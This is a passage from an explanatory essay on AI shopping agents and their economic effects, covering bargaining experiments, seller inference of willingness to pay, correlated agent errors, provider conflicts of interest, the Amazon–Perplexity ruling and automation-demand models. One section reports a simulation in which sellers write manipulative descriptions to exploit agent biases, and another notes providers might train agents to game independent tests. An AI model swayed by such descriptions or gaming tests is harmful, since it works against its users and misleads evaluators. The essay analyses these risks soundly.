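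The extra $27 that Opus got for the bike's seller came from the buyer, and the advantage would disappear if everyone had Opus. But if the best agents are expensive, people with more money will also get better prices, and their preferences will count for slightly more than their incomes alone would suggest. The sums in this case were small, and colleagues were trading things they no longer needed. Companies selling to strangers would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak agent.

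Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining in consumer markets and found that some agents negotiated much better than others, and that some overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. Bansal and colleagues (2025) released Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulated market for testing how agents search and trade.

### What an agent reveals about its user

A seller that knows how much a customer is willing to pay can charge almost that much. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a seller could learn this by talking to the customer's agent. In 720 conversations of up to four turns, a buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones with a seller's agent. Half of the buyers' agents received a description of the customer without any dollar figure, such as a consultant who often flies and wants "a reliable premium product". The other half received a maximum budget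 and strict instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the customer's willingness to pay, the true value of which ranged from $50 to $500.

The descriptions revealed much more about customers' willingness to pay than the secret budgets did. When agents had a description, the estimate rose by a dollar for each additional dollar of willingness to pay and was wrong by $48 on average. When they had a budget, it rose by only 21 cents per dollar and was wrong by $92 on average. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations did little to hide willingness to pay, because the way an agent shops also reveals it. For example, an agent that hesitates over a $40 difference probably represents someone who doesn't have much money.

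Telling the agent to be discreet therefore can't solve the problem, because the agent isn't disclosing anything in particular. Alavi and Nozari suggest changing how delegation works, such as by adding an intermediary that hides who the buyer is. Any such change would also make it harder for the agent to tailor its choices to the buyer.

Real sellers would probably learn less than this. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a certain willingness to pay, so the models could infer it using only the usual stereotypes about consultants and graduate students. An actual graduate student may be willing to pay a lot for excellent headphones after saving for a year.

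If sellers do learn this much, an agent could choose exactly what its user would have chosen and still leave the user worse off, because the price would be higher. But not everyone would lose. In the earlier cottage cheese example, the student could afford only three dollars a tub and went without at five. A shop that could tell the student from the lawyer might charge the student three dollars and the lawyer seven. The student could then buy cottage cheese again, and production would respond to a preference that didn't show up in sales when everyone paid five dollars.

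Sellers may raise prices even if they learn nothing about individual customers. When an agent is good at finding the headphones that suit you best, you are less likely to switch to another pair, so the headphone maker can charge more. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) concludes that such price increases can cancel out what consumers gain from better matches, and that evaluations of agents should take them into account.

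### What should we compare agents with?

Agents do badly compared with a perfect shopper, but so do people, who also favor products at the top of a page, respond to labels and buy things they regret. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their agents with human shoppers. Their agents also couldn't scroll, read reviews or learn about the user, and being able to do so might have improved their choices.

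Favoring the top row isn't always a mistake. Shops tend to put popular and well-reviewed products first, so a product's position is usually some evidence of its quality. In ACES it wasn't, because the positions were random. If an agent had learned the habit from ordinary shops, the experiment would make the habit look worse than it is in practice.

Matching the user's own choices perfectly might be the wrong goal. Someone who always buys the first toothpaste on the page might be glad of an agent that doesn't. Others may knowingly accept a slightly worse choice to save time. Most people would let an agent pick a lamp worth $48 to them rather than search for half an hour to find one worth $50. But someone who enjoys browsing in bookshops loses that pleasure even if the agent picks the right book.

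A better test would have the same kinds of people buy the same kinds of things, some by themselves and some through an agent, and later ask them what the purchases are worth. Waldfogel's comparison of gifts with people's own purchases did something similar. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes simpler experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, that tested how conversation with an AI affects people's choice of an e-book. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, which gives a rough idea of whether they valued it.

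There is still little field data. Payment companies count agents' orders, but those counts don't show whether buyers were pleased. Stripe's chief economist mentioned returning users, which is some evidence of satisfaction, though agents made unsuitable picks in Visa's tests. People may keep using an agent that serves them slightly badly, as Anthropic's employees might have done with Haiku. Returned goods would be a more useful measure than repeat use, at least for mistakes the buyer can see.

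### A thousand buyers and ten products

Even if agents and people make mistakes equally often, agents could change what firms produce, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 buyers each choose one of ten $10 products, and each product is the best choice for 100 of them. In 70% of purchases, the buyer gets the best product. The other 30% are careless purchases, unrelated to what the buyer wants. If these 300 purchases are spread evenly when people shop for themselves, each product sells 70 units to buyers it suits best and 30 to careless buyers. Each product's sales total 100, the same as if nobody had made a mistake. Chance would typically move each total up or down by about 7 units. With a million buyers, the typical variation would be only about 0.2% of each product's sales.

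Now suppose everyone uses the same agent, which sends all 300 careless purchases to product A. A sells 370 units and the other nine products sell 70 each. As before, 730 buyers get the product that suits them best, because 30 of the careless purchases happen to go to people who wanted A anyway. But a larger market no longer helps, because A would still have 37% of sales with a million buyers.

If making a unit costs $6 and each firm also has a fixed cost of $320, a product has to sell 80 units to cover its costs. All ten products sell enough when people choose for themselves, because their mistakes are scattered across the products. When the agent's mistakes all favor A, the other nine products lose money and are eventually withdrawn, leaving only 100 of the 1,000 buyers able to get what suits them best. Most of the harm comes from these closures, and it affects people for whom the agent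 had been choosing correctly.

Higher prices might prevent some of this. A price rise of about 6% would save the nine products if they lost no more customers, but agents in ACES were about as sensitive to price as people are, so some customers would probably leave. Of A's 370 sales, 300 don't depend on whether it suits the buyer, so its maker has less reason to improve it and may be able to charge more. The maker could also afford to charge less, since its fixed cost is now spread over more units. A rival that made a better product wouldn't win those 300 purchases unless the agent noticed the improvement, so the rival might do better to spend the money rewriting its product description.

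Using several models helps only somewhat. Suppose three agents serve 53%, 19% and 18% of buyers, as on Forter's network, and each has a different favorite. Suppose also that the remaining 10% of buyers spread their mistakes evenly.

| | People's scattered mistakes | One agent for everyone | Three main agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who get their best product at first | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| Sales of the most popular product | 100 | 370 | 232 |
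| Sales of the least popular product | 100 | 70 | 73 |
| Products that sell at least 80 units | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Only the three favorites out of ten survive. The agents might also share a favorite. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all the agents it covered relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so different brands of agent may make the same mistakes. Latent Space found that in 28 of 161 categories, all the leading models it surveyed had the same dominant first choice, though that may be because one product is the best. The models didn't all agree on a first choice in the other 133 categories, which gives more products a chance.

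People's mistakes are less independent than the example assumes, because people read the same bestseller lists and see the same advertisements. Agents could also support more variety than people do if they use their longer searches to find obscure products that suit particular users. They could also make fewer mistakes. If only 10% of the agent's purchases were careless, the nine other products would sell 90 units each and survive, even though every mistake still favored A.

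The effect of shared mistakes also depends on how many people use agents. With the original error rate, the nine products stay above 80 units until two thirds of buyers rely on the same agent. At the current share of about 0.05% of orders, fewer than one of the 1,000 buyers would use an agent, so shared mistakes can have little effect on which products survive today. If agents did most of the buying, a model update could move the 300 careless purchases from A to B overnight. B's maker might need a year or more to build enough capacity, and the next update might not keep B the favorite.

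## Whose interests do the companies behind shopping agents serve?

Shopping agents could make markets follow people's preferences more closely by doing the searching and haggling that most people don't bother to do. But someone other than the user often pays the companies that run them. Meta lets most people use Muse for free and plans to charge sellers, while retailers offer agents that sell the retailers' own goods. A company paid only by its agent's users has less reason to favor any seller, though its agent still depends on what shops let it access.

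### What cheap search and bargaining could do

Besides paying, a buyer has to find the product, compare it with others, perhaps negotiate, and check that the seller delivers. Economists call the effort this takes *transaction costs*, and Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using markets is costly. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of this work for almost nothing.

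People stand to gain most from an agent when the other party has more practice. A family may buy a home once a decade, while the realtor sells homes all year, and an agent that has learned from many sales could make up some of the difference in experience. Many people also choose phone contracts that don't fit their usage, and phone companies profit from the mismatch. An agent with data on its user's habits could pick a better contract.

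Agents can also spend longer negotiating than a person would want to. For a holiday rental, an agent could start eighteen months ahead and bargain with dozens of owners at once.

If agents consistently buy better products, producers have more reason to improve what they sell and less reason to spend on marketing. Producers might also learn more about what buyers want. A dairy learns from a sale only that somebody paid five dollars for a tub of cottage cheese. Agents could report that several hundred people nearby would pay six dollars for a tub without lumps. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of information to lead to more customized products.

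They are most excited about ways of organizing markets that used to demand too much of the participants. One is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Each job seeker applies to their favorite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But everyone has to rank all their options, which is impractical with thousands of jobs. An agent could work out a ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants.

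Agents could make some awkward questions safe to ask. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If every applicant's agent had to ask every permitted question, the employer would learn nothing about an applicant from the question.

### Problems that remain when effort is free

Some effort is useful because it limits how many requests people send each other. If 100 people each apply for five of 100 jobs, employers receive 500 applications. If agents apply for every job on everyone's behalf, employers receive 10,000 applications for the same 100 jobs. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some limit, for instance by charging for each post or application.

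Sellers can also make prices harder to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees. The internet largely didn't make shops charge the same price for the same product, though many economists predicted it would.

Other limits are mathematical. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) discusses a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each keep secret what an item is worth to them, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Suppose a used bike is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely. Even under the best procedure, they trade only if the bike is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, and faster computers can't recover them. The missed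 trades are the least valuable ones, so the buyer and seller still get 84% of the possible gain.

Agents also cannot make scarce things plentiful. Aldridge points out that common standards now exist for connecting agents to tools, paying and proving identity, but none for deciding who gets an item that many agents want. Aldridge proposes having agents report how much their users care about a few features, such as performance and design, and matching users with products on that basis. In one example, three users rank three products in the same order, so however the products are divided, at least one user does worse than they could expect from a random draw. A market would give the best product to whoever paid most, so who gets it would depend partly on who has money.

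### Who pays for the agent?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many shops, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the shop lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes.

Retailers already offer shoppers their own agents. Walmart introduced one called Sparky in June 2025, and the company's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025) lists searching for products and summarizing reviews among its uses. Walmart, Tesco and Albertsons all have assistants that turn a question about dinner into a full basket, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart, Tesco and Albertsons Turn Dinner Questions Into Instant Carts*. A retailer can give its agent exact stock and price data, but it has little reason to let the agent mention that another shop sells the same product for less. This conflict of interest is at least obvious, since shoppers don't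 expect Walmart's assistant to recommend Aldi.

It is less obvious whose interests an independent AI company such as Meta serves. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had Muse accounts by late October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that most people would use Muse for free, that businesses would probably pay a fee on purchases it helps to arrange, and that heavy users could subscribe. Meta usually builds a large audience before it tries to make money. It will start "somewhat sooner" with Muse, partly because agents are expensive to run, according to *Meta's Muse AI* (K S).

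The effect on users depends on how Meta sets the fee. Suppose every seller pays 3%. Meta would earn 90 cents on a $30 lamp, $1.50 on a $50 lamp, and nothing if Muse recommended keeping the old one. That gives Meta a mild reason to encourage spending. Now suppose sellers can offer different rates, and the maker of one $30 lamp pays 15% while the maker of an equally good $30 lamp pays 3%. Meta would earn $3.60 more by recommending the first lamp, which is a much stronger incentive. Sellers would probably recover some of the fee by raising prices, so people who never use Muse would pay part of it.

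Meta also earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. On its second-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) reported that 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI tools for making ads. Many of the sellers whose products Muse compares will therefore be Meta's customers. This gives Meta a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Muse favors those sellers. Shahidi and colleagues think many agents could end up free and funded by ads, as search engines are, because software is cheap to copy and each increase in computing improves an agent's choices less than the last.

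A company funded by subscriptions earns the same whichever product its agent picks, but it has an incentive to save money by limiting the computing used for each purchase. If users pay by the amount of computing, the company instead gains when the agent uses more than it needs. Businesses may also be paying the company. Meta's plan, for example, combines user subscriptions with fees from businesses.

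| Arrangement | Who pays | What earns the company more | What the user can't easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer's own agent | Shoppers, through prices, and brands that want prominence | Larger baskets and products with higher margins | Better offers at other shops |
| An AI company that sellers pay | Sellers, through fees or ads | More spending, and sellers who pay higher rates | The fee, and the products it passed over |
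| An AI company that only users pay | Subscribers | More subscribers, and less computing per request | How thoroughly the agent searched |

Competition may do little about mistakes that users can't see, because users who don't notice them have less reason to switch agents. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and didn't seem to notice.

Even an independent agent may rely on a retailer's choices. According to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026), Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini* (Kang, 2026) describes how Walmart has also partnered with Alphabet, Google's parent company, on shopping inside the Gemini assistant. A user who chooses an outside agent to avoid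 a shop's bias may therefore still get a shortlist that the shop put together.

### When a ranking and a sales pitch reinforce each other

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) uses a computer simulation to examine what could happen when a marketplace controls the ranking and sellers write the descriptions. A formula stands in for the AI agent, so the study involved no real shoppers or AI models.

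Six sellers offer products whose quality ranges from 0.90 down to 0.20 and whose prices range from 0.49 down to 0.32. The agent gives each product a score:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + biases

The agent is more likely to choose a product with a higher score. Being among the first three on the list adds 0.90 to the score, and being first adds another 0.40. A badge from the marketplace adds 1.20. A manipulative description adds up to 1.50, but less if the product is far down the list.

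The marketplace decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments. Sellers decide how much to pay and how much to tailor their descriptions to the agent. They all learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, repeating whatever earned them more, and none of them needs to know that the agent is biased.

The two tactics reinforce each other because a description works best in the positions the agent attends to most. A description that adds 1.0 to the score of a product at the top multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 2.7, but the same description multiplies them by only about 1.35 in the least visible position. The best products therefore gain the most from their descriptions if the ranking depends on quality, but bad products can benefit too if sellers can buy the top positions.

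Affonso measures consumers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. This gain averaged 0.303 in a fair market. It fell by 27% when only the marketplace learned. It rose by almost 10% when only the sellers learned, because better sellers earned more per sale and could invest more in their descriptions. When everyone learned at once, it fell by 37%, compared with the loss of about 17% expected from adding the two separate effects. Consumers lost in all 100 runs of the simulation.

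Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion*. It is "vertical" because a marketplace and its sellers are at different stages of the same sale, and "tacit" because they never communicate. "Collusion" seems the wrong word, since nobody agrees to anything and the sellers' profits fall as well. But it still poses a legal problem, because competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals, and here there would be none.

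The size of the loss depends on strong assumptions. The marketplace is assumed to earn money only from the winning seller's payment for prominence, with no commission on sales, and never to lose a disappointed customer, so a worse ranking doesn't reduce its income. A real marketplace that sold bad headphones would get returns and lose some shoppers to competitors.

The simulated agent also gives little weight to quality or price. With the weights above and no biases, it would choose the best product 17.1% of the time and the worst 16.2%. Consumers' average gain would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 they get when everyone exploits the biases. Consumers do well in the fair market because the best product is at the top of the list with a badge, and the agent's biases lead it to that product. The simulation therefore shows how much harm a dishonest ranking can do to a buyer who relies on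 it almost completely.

Real agents rely on rankings less than the simulated agent does. A 1% price rise makes the simulated agent only about 0.1% less likely to choose a product, while Allouah and colleagues measured a drop of 1.6% to 2.2% in actual models from 2025. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from combining the two tactics fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6, so the agent's indifference accounts for only part of that harm.

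Sellers' tactics hurt consumers only when the ranking depended entirely on payments. When payments counted for two thirds and quality for one third, the tactics still helped consumers. The 37% loss is therefore a poor forecast for any actual marketplace. Affonso more usefully concludes that the marketplace can do more than the sellers to prevent the harm, because it controls the ranking.

### Can a shop keep agents out?

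An agent that compares several shops depends less on any one ranking, but only if the shops give it access. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

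The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on what to click, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and the user is the one visiting Amazon, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian equivalent. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

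Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

This is a narrow victory for agents. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" and left other legal claims open. They also wrote that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users.

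The ruling may not protect every kind of agent either. Muse can keep comparing products after its user closes the app, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), so it presumably runs partly on Meta's computers. A court might decide that Meta, unlike Perplexity, is the one visiting the shop.

The ruling also does not oblige a shop to make its website work for agents. Amazon blocks Muse, while Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online stores, has let Muse use its checkout (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). A shop that blocks automated visitors now also turns away people who want to buy.

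Amazon has a fair argument for controlling outside agents' access to its site. It pays to collect reviews, check sellers and keep product data up to date, and an outside agent can use all of this without seeing any ads. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, warn that platforms may invest too little in their data if nobody compensates them, but also that strict limits on access could stifle competition. Charging agents for access would address the first problem without causing the second, provided the charge is modest and the same for everyone. A complete block is the worst outcome for users, because their agents can't check whether Amazon is cheaper.

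### Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?

People have reason to hesitate before letting AI spend their money, because they will often be the ones who pay for a mistake.

Meta requires a separate approval for every purchase through Muse, even when the user has connected the store and saved a card. This prevents surprise orders. It also makes it hard for the user to claim that they didn't authorize the purchase, although they approved it without seeing the products Muse passed over.

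In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized credit card charges, and the bank or the shop covers the rest. That rule covers theft, but not a poor choice by someone who had permission to use the card. It is less clear who pays when a user tells an agent to spend no more than $100 and it spends $300. The user probably pays if the agent is a tool, because the order then resembles a typing error, but has a better case for a refund if the agent is more like an employee who ignored instructions. Banks have a direct interest in the answer, since they or the shops cover the charge if it counts as unauthorized. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, but only for the purposes of hacking law.

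Returning the product is often easier than arguing about blame. Shoppers in the European Union can send back most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, and travel accounts for much of what agents spend.

The law could also make the provider pay, either only when it was careless (*negligence*) or whenever its agent caused the loss (*strict liability*). Shahidi and colleagues describe this choice as unresolved. A new EU directive extends strict liability to software from December 9, 2026, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purchases that disappoint the buyer.

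Providers might be able to afford strict liability for agents that ignore a user's instructions. If one order in 50 broke an instruction and cost the user $50, full compensation would cost the provider an average of $1 per order. A 3% fee on the average agent order that Forter recorded, $218, would bring in about $6.50. Liability would also give the provider a reason to make the agent ask when it was unsure. Making the provider pay for every choice that a user regrets would work less well, because people could use things for a week and then blame the agent.

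### When is the user really the principal?

A shopping agent comes closest to serving its user when its provider takes no money from sellers, the agent can search competing shops, and the provider pays if the agent ignores an instruction. Each condition does little without the others. If the provider takes no money from sellers but the agent gets its shortlist from Walmart, the agent still passes on Walmart's ranking. An agent that can search every shop may still favor whichever seller pays its provider most.

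It would also help if users could take their shopping history to another agent, since otherwise the longer they stay, the more they lose by leaving. They would still need to know when to leave. Independent testers could help by giving each agent requests with a known best answer and checking whether its mistakes favor the sellers that pay its provider. Providers might train their agents to do well on these tests, so the testers would have to keep changing the requests.

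Not everyone will want to pay for a more faithful agent. Suppose it costs $10 a month, and the alternative is a free agent, funded by sellers, whose worse choices lose its users 2% of what they spend. Someone who spends $300 a month loses only $6, less than the subscription fee, but someone who spends $3,000 loses $60 and would be better off subscribing. As with better bargaining agents, the advantage would go to people with more money.

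How sellers pay matters more for the person who spends $300. If every seller paid the free agent's provider the same percentage of the price, the provider would have no reason to prefer one $30 lamp to another, but it would still earn more from a $50 lamp. A flat fee per order would also remove the incentive to recommend the more expensive lamp. The provider would still gain from every additional purchase, so the user would have to decide without its help whether they needed a lamp.

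## What is produced if most income goes to owners of capital?

Even a shopping agent that follows its user's preferences perfectly can spend only that user's money, and people may have much less money if machines can do their work. If most income went to owners of capital, firms would probably still find buyers, because owners can spend or invest what workers no longer earn. But owners are unlikely to buy the same things as workers, so firms would probably sell different products. In some economic models, owners leave so much unspent that production shrinks.

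### Who will buy the products?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford on a common worry. Ford argues that widespread automation must eventually send a mass-market economy into decline, because the people who depend on jobs for their income are also its customers.

This leaves out the people who receive the money that workers no longer earn. When a dairy replaces a packer with a machine and keeps its prices the same, the packer's wage becomes profit for the dairy or income for the machine's maker. If the dairy cuts its prices, its customers have more money left for other things.

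In the earlier worked example, workers received 60 of a total income of 100, and sellers of the basic good took in 56. If machines did all the work, owners would receive the whole 100. Assuming their tastes stayed the same, owners who spent everything would spend 20 on the basic good and 80 on the premium good. If they invested half, they would spend 10 and 40 on the two goods, and the other 50 would pay for machines, buildings and research. Total demand is 100 in all three cases, but in the last two, workers have no influence over what firms make.

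Total demand falls only if people save some of their income and nobody borrows those savings to invest. Economists who expect automation to shrink the economy therefore have to explain why the savings wouldn't be invested, and those who expect growth still have to say what the economy would produce.

### Why firms may automate too much

A 2026 model of competing firms describes how an industry could damage its own market even if every manager saw it coming. Each firm has a number of tasks that either a worker or an AI system can do. The model uses four quantities:

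- w is the wage for a task, here 1.
- c is the cost of having AI do the task, here 0.3.
- λ (lambda) is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, here 0.8.
- η (eta) is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits, here 0.3.

A firm that automates a task saves w − c, or 0.70. The displaced worker's income falls by 0.70 after counting new earnings and benefits, so the worker spends λ(1−η)w, or 0.56, less on the industry's products. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated loses only a tenth of those sales, 0.056, and its rivals lose the other 0.504. The firm automates because it saves more than it loses.

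Suppose also that reorganizing work around AI is easy at first and gets harder, so that the extra cost per task rises steadily from 0 for the first task to 1 for the last. Each firm then automates about 64% of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at 14%, because they would take into account the sales lost by all of them. At 64%, their combined profit is lower than if nobody had automated anything, so owners lose as well as workers.

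A firm that chose to automate less would still lose sales when its rivals' laid-off workers bought less, and it would give up the savings from automation. For the same reason, an agreement among firms to automate slowly would not last, since each would gain by breaking it. The problem gets worse with more competitors, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs. A monopolist would automate the amount that maximizes the industry's profits.

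More productive AI also makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others by producing more, but the gains cancel out when they all do it. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but wages would have to fall to about the cost of AI to remove it completely.

### How much of their profits would owners have to spend?

So far, owners have spent none of their profits in the industry. If they do spend some, they replace part of the lost sales. In the simplest version of the model, where reorganizing costs nothing, automation stops hurting rivals' sales once the share of profits that owners spend on the industry's products is at least

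λ(1−η)w / (w−c)

With the numbers above, each automated task takes 0.56 from the industry's sales and adds 0.70 to profits, so owners have to spend 0.56 / 0.70 = 80% of the added profit on the industry's products to replace the lost sales. If AI cost 0.6 per task instead of 0.3, each task would add only 0.40 to profits and owners would have to spend 140% of that, which they could do only by drawing on other money.

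When reorganizing is costly, even 80% is not enough. Firms would still automate half of their tasks instead of 14%, because spending on reorganizing leaves their owners with less money to spend at other firms.

The condition concerns one industry, so it doesn't test whether the whole economy can find buyers. It treats whatever owners spend elsewhere, and whatever firms pay for AI, as lost, even though other businesses, such as boatyards and chip factories, receive that money. The paper argues that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs elsewhere would also reduce that industry's sales. This is a fair point about mass-market industries, which all depend on the same wage earners. But it means the model better supports the claim that those industries would lose customers than the claim that total demand would collapse.

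The model also measures money rather than goods. If AI makes production much cheaper, an industry's revenue can fall even as its customers get more goods. Falling profits together with mass layoffs would best confirm the theory, but so far AI has not displaced enough workers, or displaced them fast enough, to produce that pattern.

### Which policies work in this model?

The table shows what several policies would do in the ten-firm example with rising reorganization costs. A policy corrects the problem if the two percentages match.

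| Policy | Tasks that firms automate | Tasks they would automate if they decided together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 14% |
| Tax of 0.504 on each automated task | 14% | 14% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 65% | 67% | 42% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 50% | 14% |
| The same basic income for everyone | 64% | 14% |
| A tax on profits | 64% | 14% |

Only the automation tax closes the gap completely, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. Retraining narrows the gap and would close it if displaced workers recovered all their lost income. If these workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, since each would receive only part of the extra spending.

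Sharing profits with workers helps because they spend some of the money in the industry, but no firm would do it voluntarily. An agreement among nine of the ten firms would bring its members down to about 20%, if they kept to it. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision, since the choice that gives a firm the largest profit before tax also gives it the largest profit after tax. A basic income raises every firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates, so it doesn't change the decision either. It may also attract new firms, which would make the problem slightly worse.

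A basic income and a profit tax "fail" here only because the test is how much firms automate. Either could still restore some of displaced workers' influence over production by giving them money to spend. A payment only to displaced workers would also do better than the table shows, since it would raise the share of income they recover. To levy the automation tax, a government would have to find out which tasks a firm had automated, and firms could move the work abroad to avoid it.

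### What if owners have all they want?

Owners might leave money unspent because they already have enough. Imas illustrates this with a story he credits to Tom Cunningham. In the story, 100 workers and 10 owners live on an island and eat fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to picking coconuts. They may gain from this, because fish are now cheap. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other work to move to, so they earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

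He turns the story into a numerical model. At first, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they get, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, 62 cents of each extra dollar of income is spent. People also buy 38 units' worth of goods whatever their income, so output settles at 100, since 38 plus 62% of 100 is 100. Then AI cuts workers' share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. The lower prices raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, because people don't want much more of what they already have. On average, 23.5 cents of each extra dollar is now spent, and output falls to about 52.

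With the fixed part of spending at 40, output in the model would begin to shrink once the labor share fell below about 57%, only three points under where it started. The US labor share has fallen by about seven points since 2000, yet the economy has grown. Much else changed over those years, including what people could buy, but the comparison suggests that the model leaves out something important.

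The first version of Imas's model leaves out investment. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall and firms borrow the money to build things. A second version adds investment but limits how far interest rates can fall. Investment makes up 15% of output before AI. Afterwards, it would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. If firms can't find enough worthwhile projects, output drops to about 37.

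Imas himself thinks that advanced AI will "probably not" cause negative growth, though he expects weak demand to slow growth. For growth to turn negative, the labor share would have to fall very far before governments or workers adjusted, and owners would have to stop finding new things to want. People have come to want things that earlier generations didn't foresee, such as air conditioning and video games.

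### Fewer goods for the mass market

Production can change a great deal even if owners spend everything. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, assumes that people buy one of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Workshops can make any good by an older method. A company with a modern method can make it more cheaply but has to pay skilled staff to run the business however little it sells, so mass production is worthwhile only with enough customers. In the model, AI replaces the skilled staff.

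Suppose there are 100 people besides the owners. Each good sells for $1 and costs 50 cents per unit to mass-produce, plus a fixed $10 for skilled staff. At first, 70 people earn $10 and 30 skilled workers earn $15. Everyone buys the ten necessities, and only the skilled workers can also afford the five luxuries. When AI takes over the skilled work, everyone earns $10 and the luxuries lose their mass market.

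| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and $5 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $10 or $15 | $10 | $15 |
| Mass-produced goods | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Profit on each necessity | $40 | $50 | $16.67 |
| Profit on each luxury | $5 | $0 | $16.67 |
| Total profit | $425 | $500 | $250 |

Owners as a group gain from AI, since total profit rises from $425 to $500, but owners who sold to the middle class lose. The "collapse" in the title is therefore a collapse in middle-class consumption, and most owners remain well off despite it.

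The owners spend their profits on small amounts of a very wide range of goods. They buy too little of any one good to justify mass production, so workshops make these goods by older methods. If each item takes a workshop one hour of ordinary labor at $1, the owners' purchases take up 425 of the 1,000 hours that ordinary workers supply before AI and 500, or half, afterwards. All the workers are employed and all the money is spent.

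The last column of the table shows why owners might disagree about redistribution. A tax of two thirds on profits could pay everyone $5. Luxury makers would want it because they would get their customers back, while necessity makers would oppose it because everybody buys their products anyway. In a version where owners lobby with money, necessity makers outbid the others and prevent redistribution. If they expected a tax this high, they would rather block AI, since total profit would be lower than before AI.

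These results depend on AI replacing skilled staff while ordinary workers keep their wages. If machines could also do ordinary work, people might no longer afford necessities, and even the companies that make necessities could end up worse off because of AI.

### Would the rich pay for human labor?

Owners with more machine-made goods than they could use might still want things that only people can provide, such as a concert by human musicians. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste of this kind could keep the labor share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

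10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services no more than 1. So people care much less about human services, and could live happily without any.

But the supply of human services can't grow much, because labor per person is limited. Suppose L stays at 1. When K is also 1, people spend about 9% of their money on human services. When machines produce five times as much, another machine-made item adds so little benefit that this share rises to 52%. At ten times as much, it is 99%. Nearly all income then goes to workers, so markets follow their preferences again.

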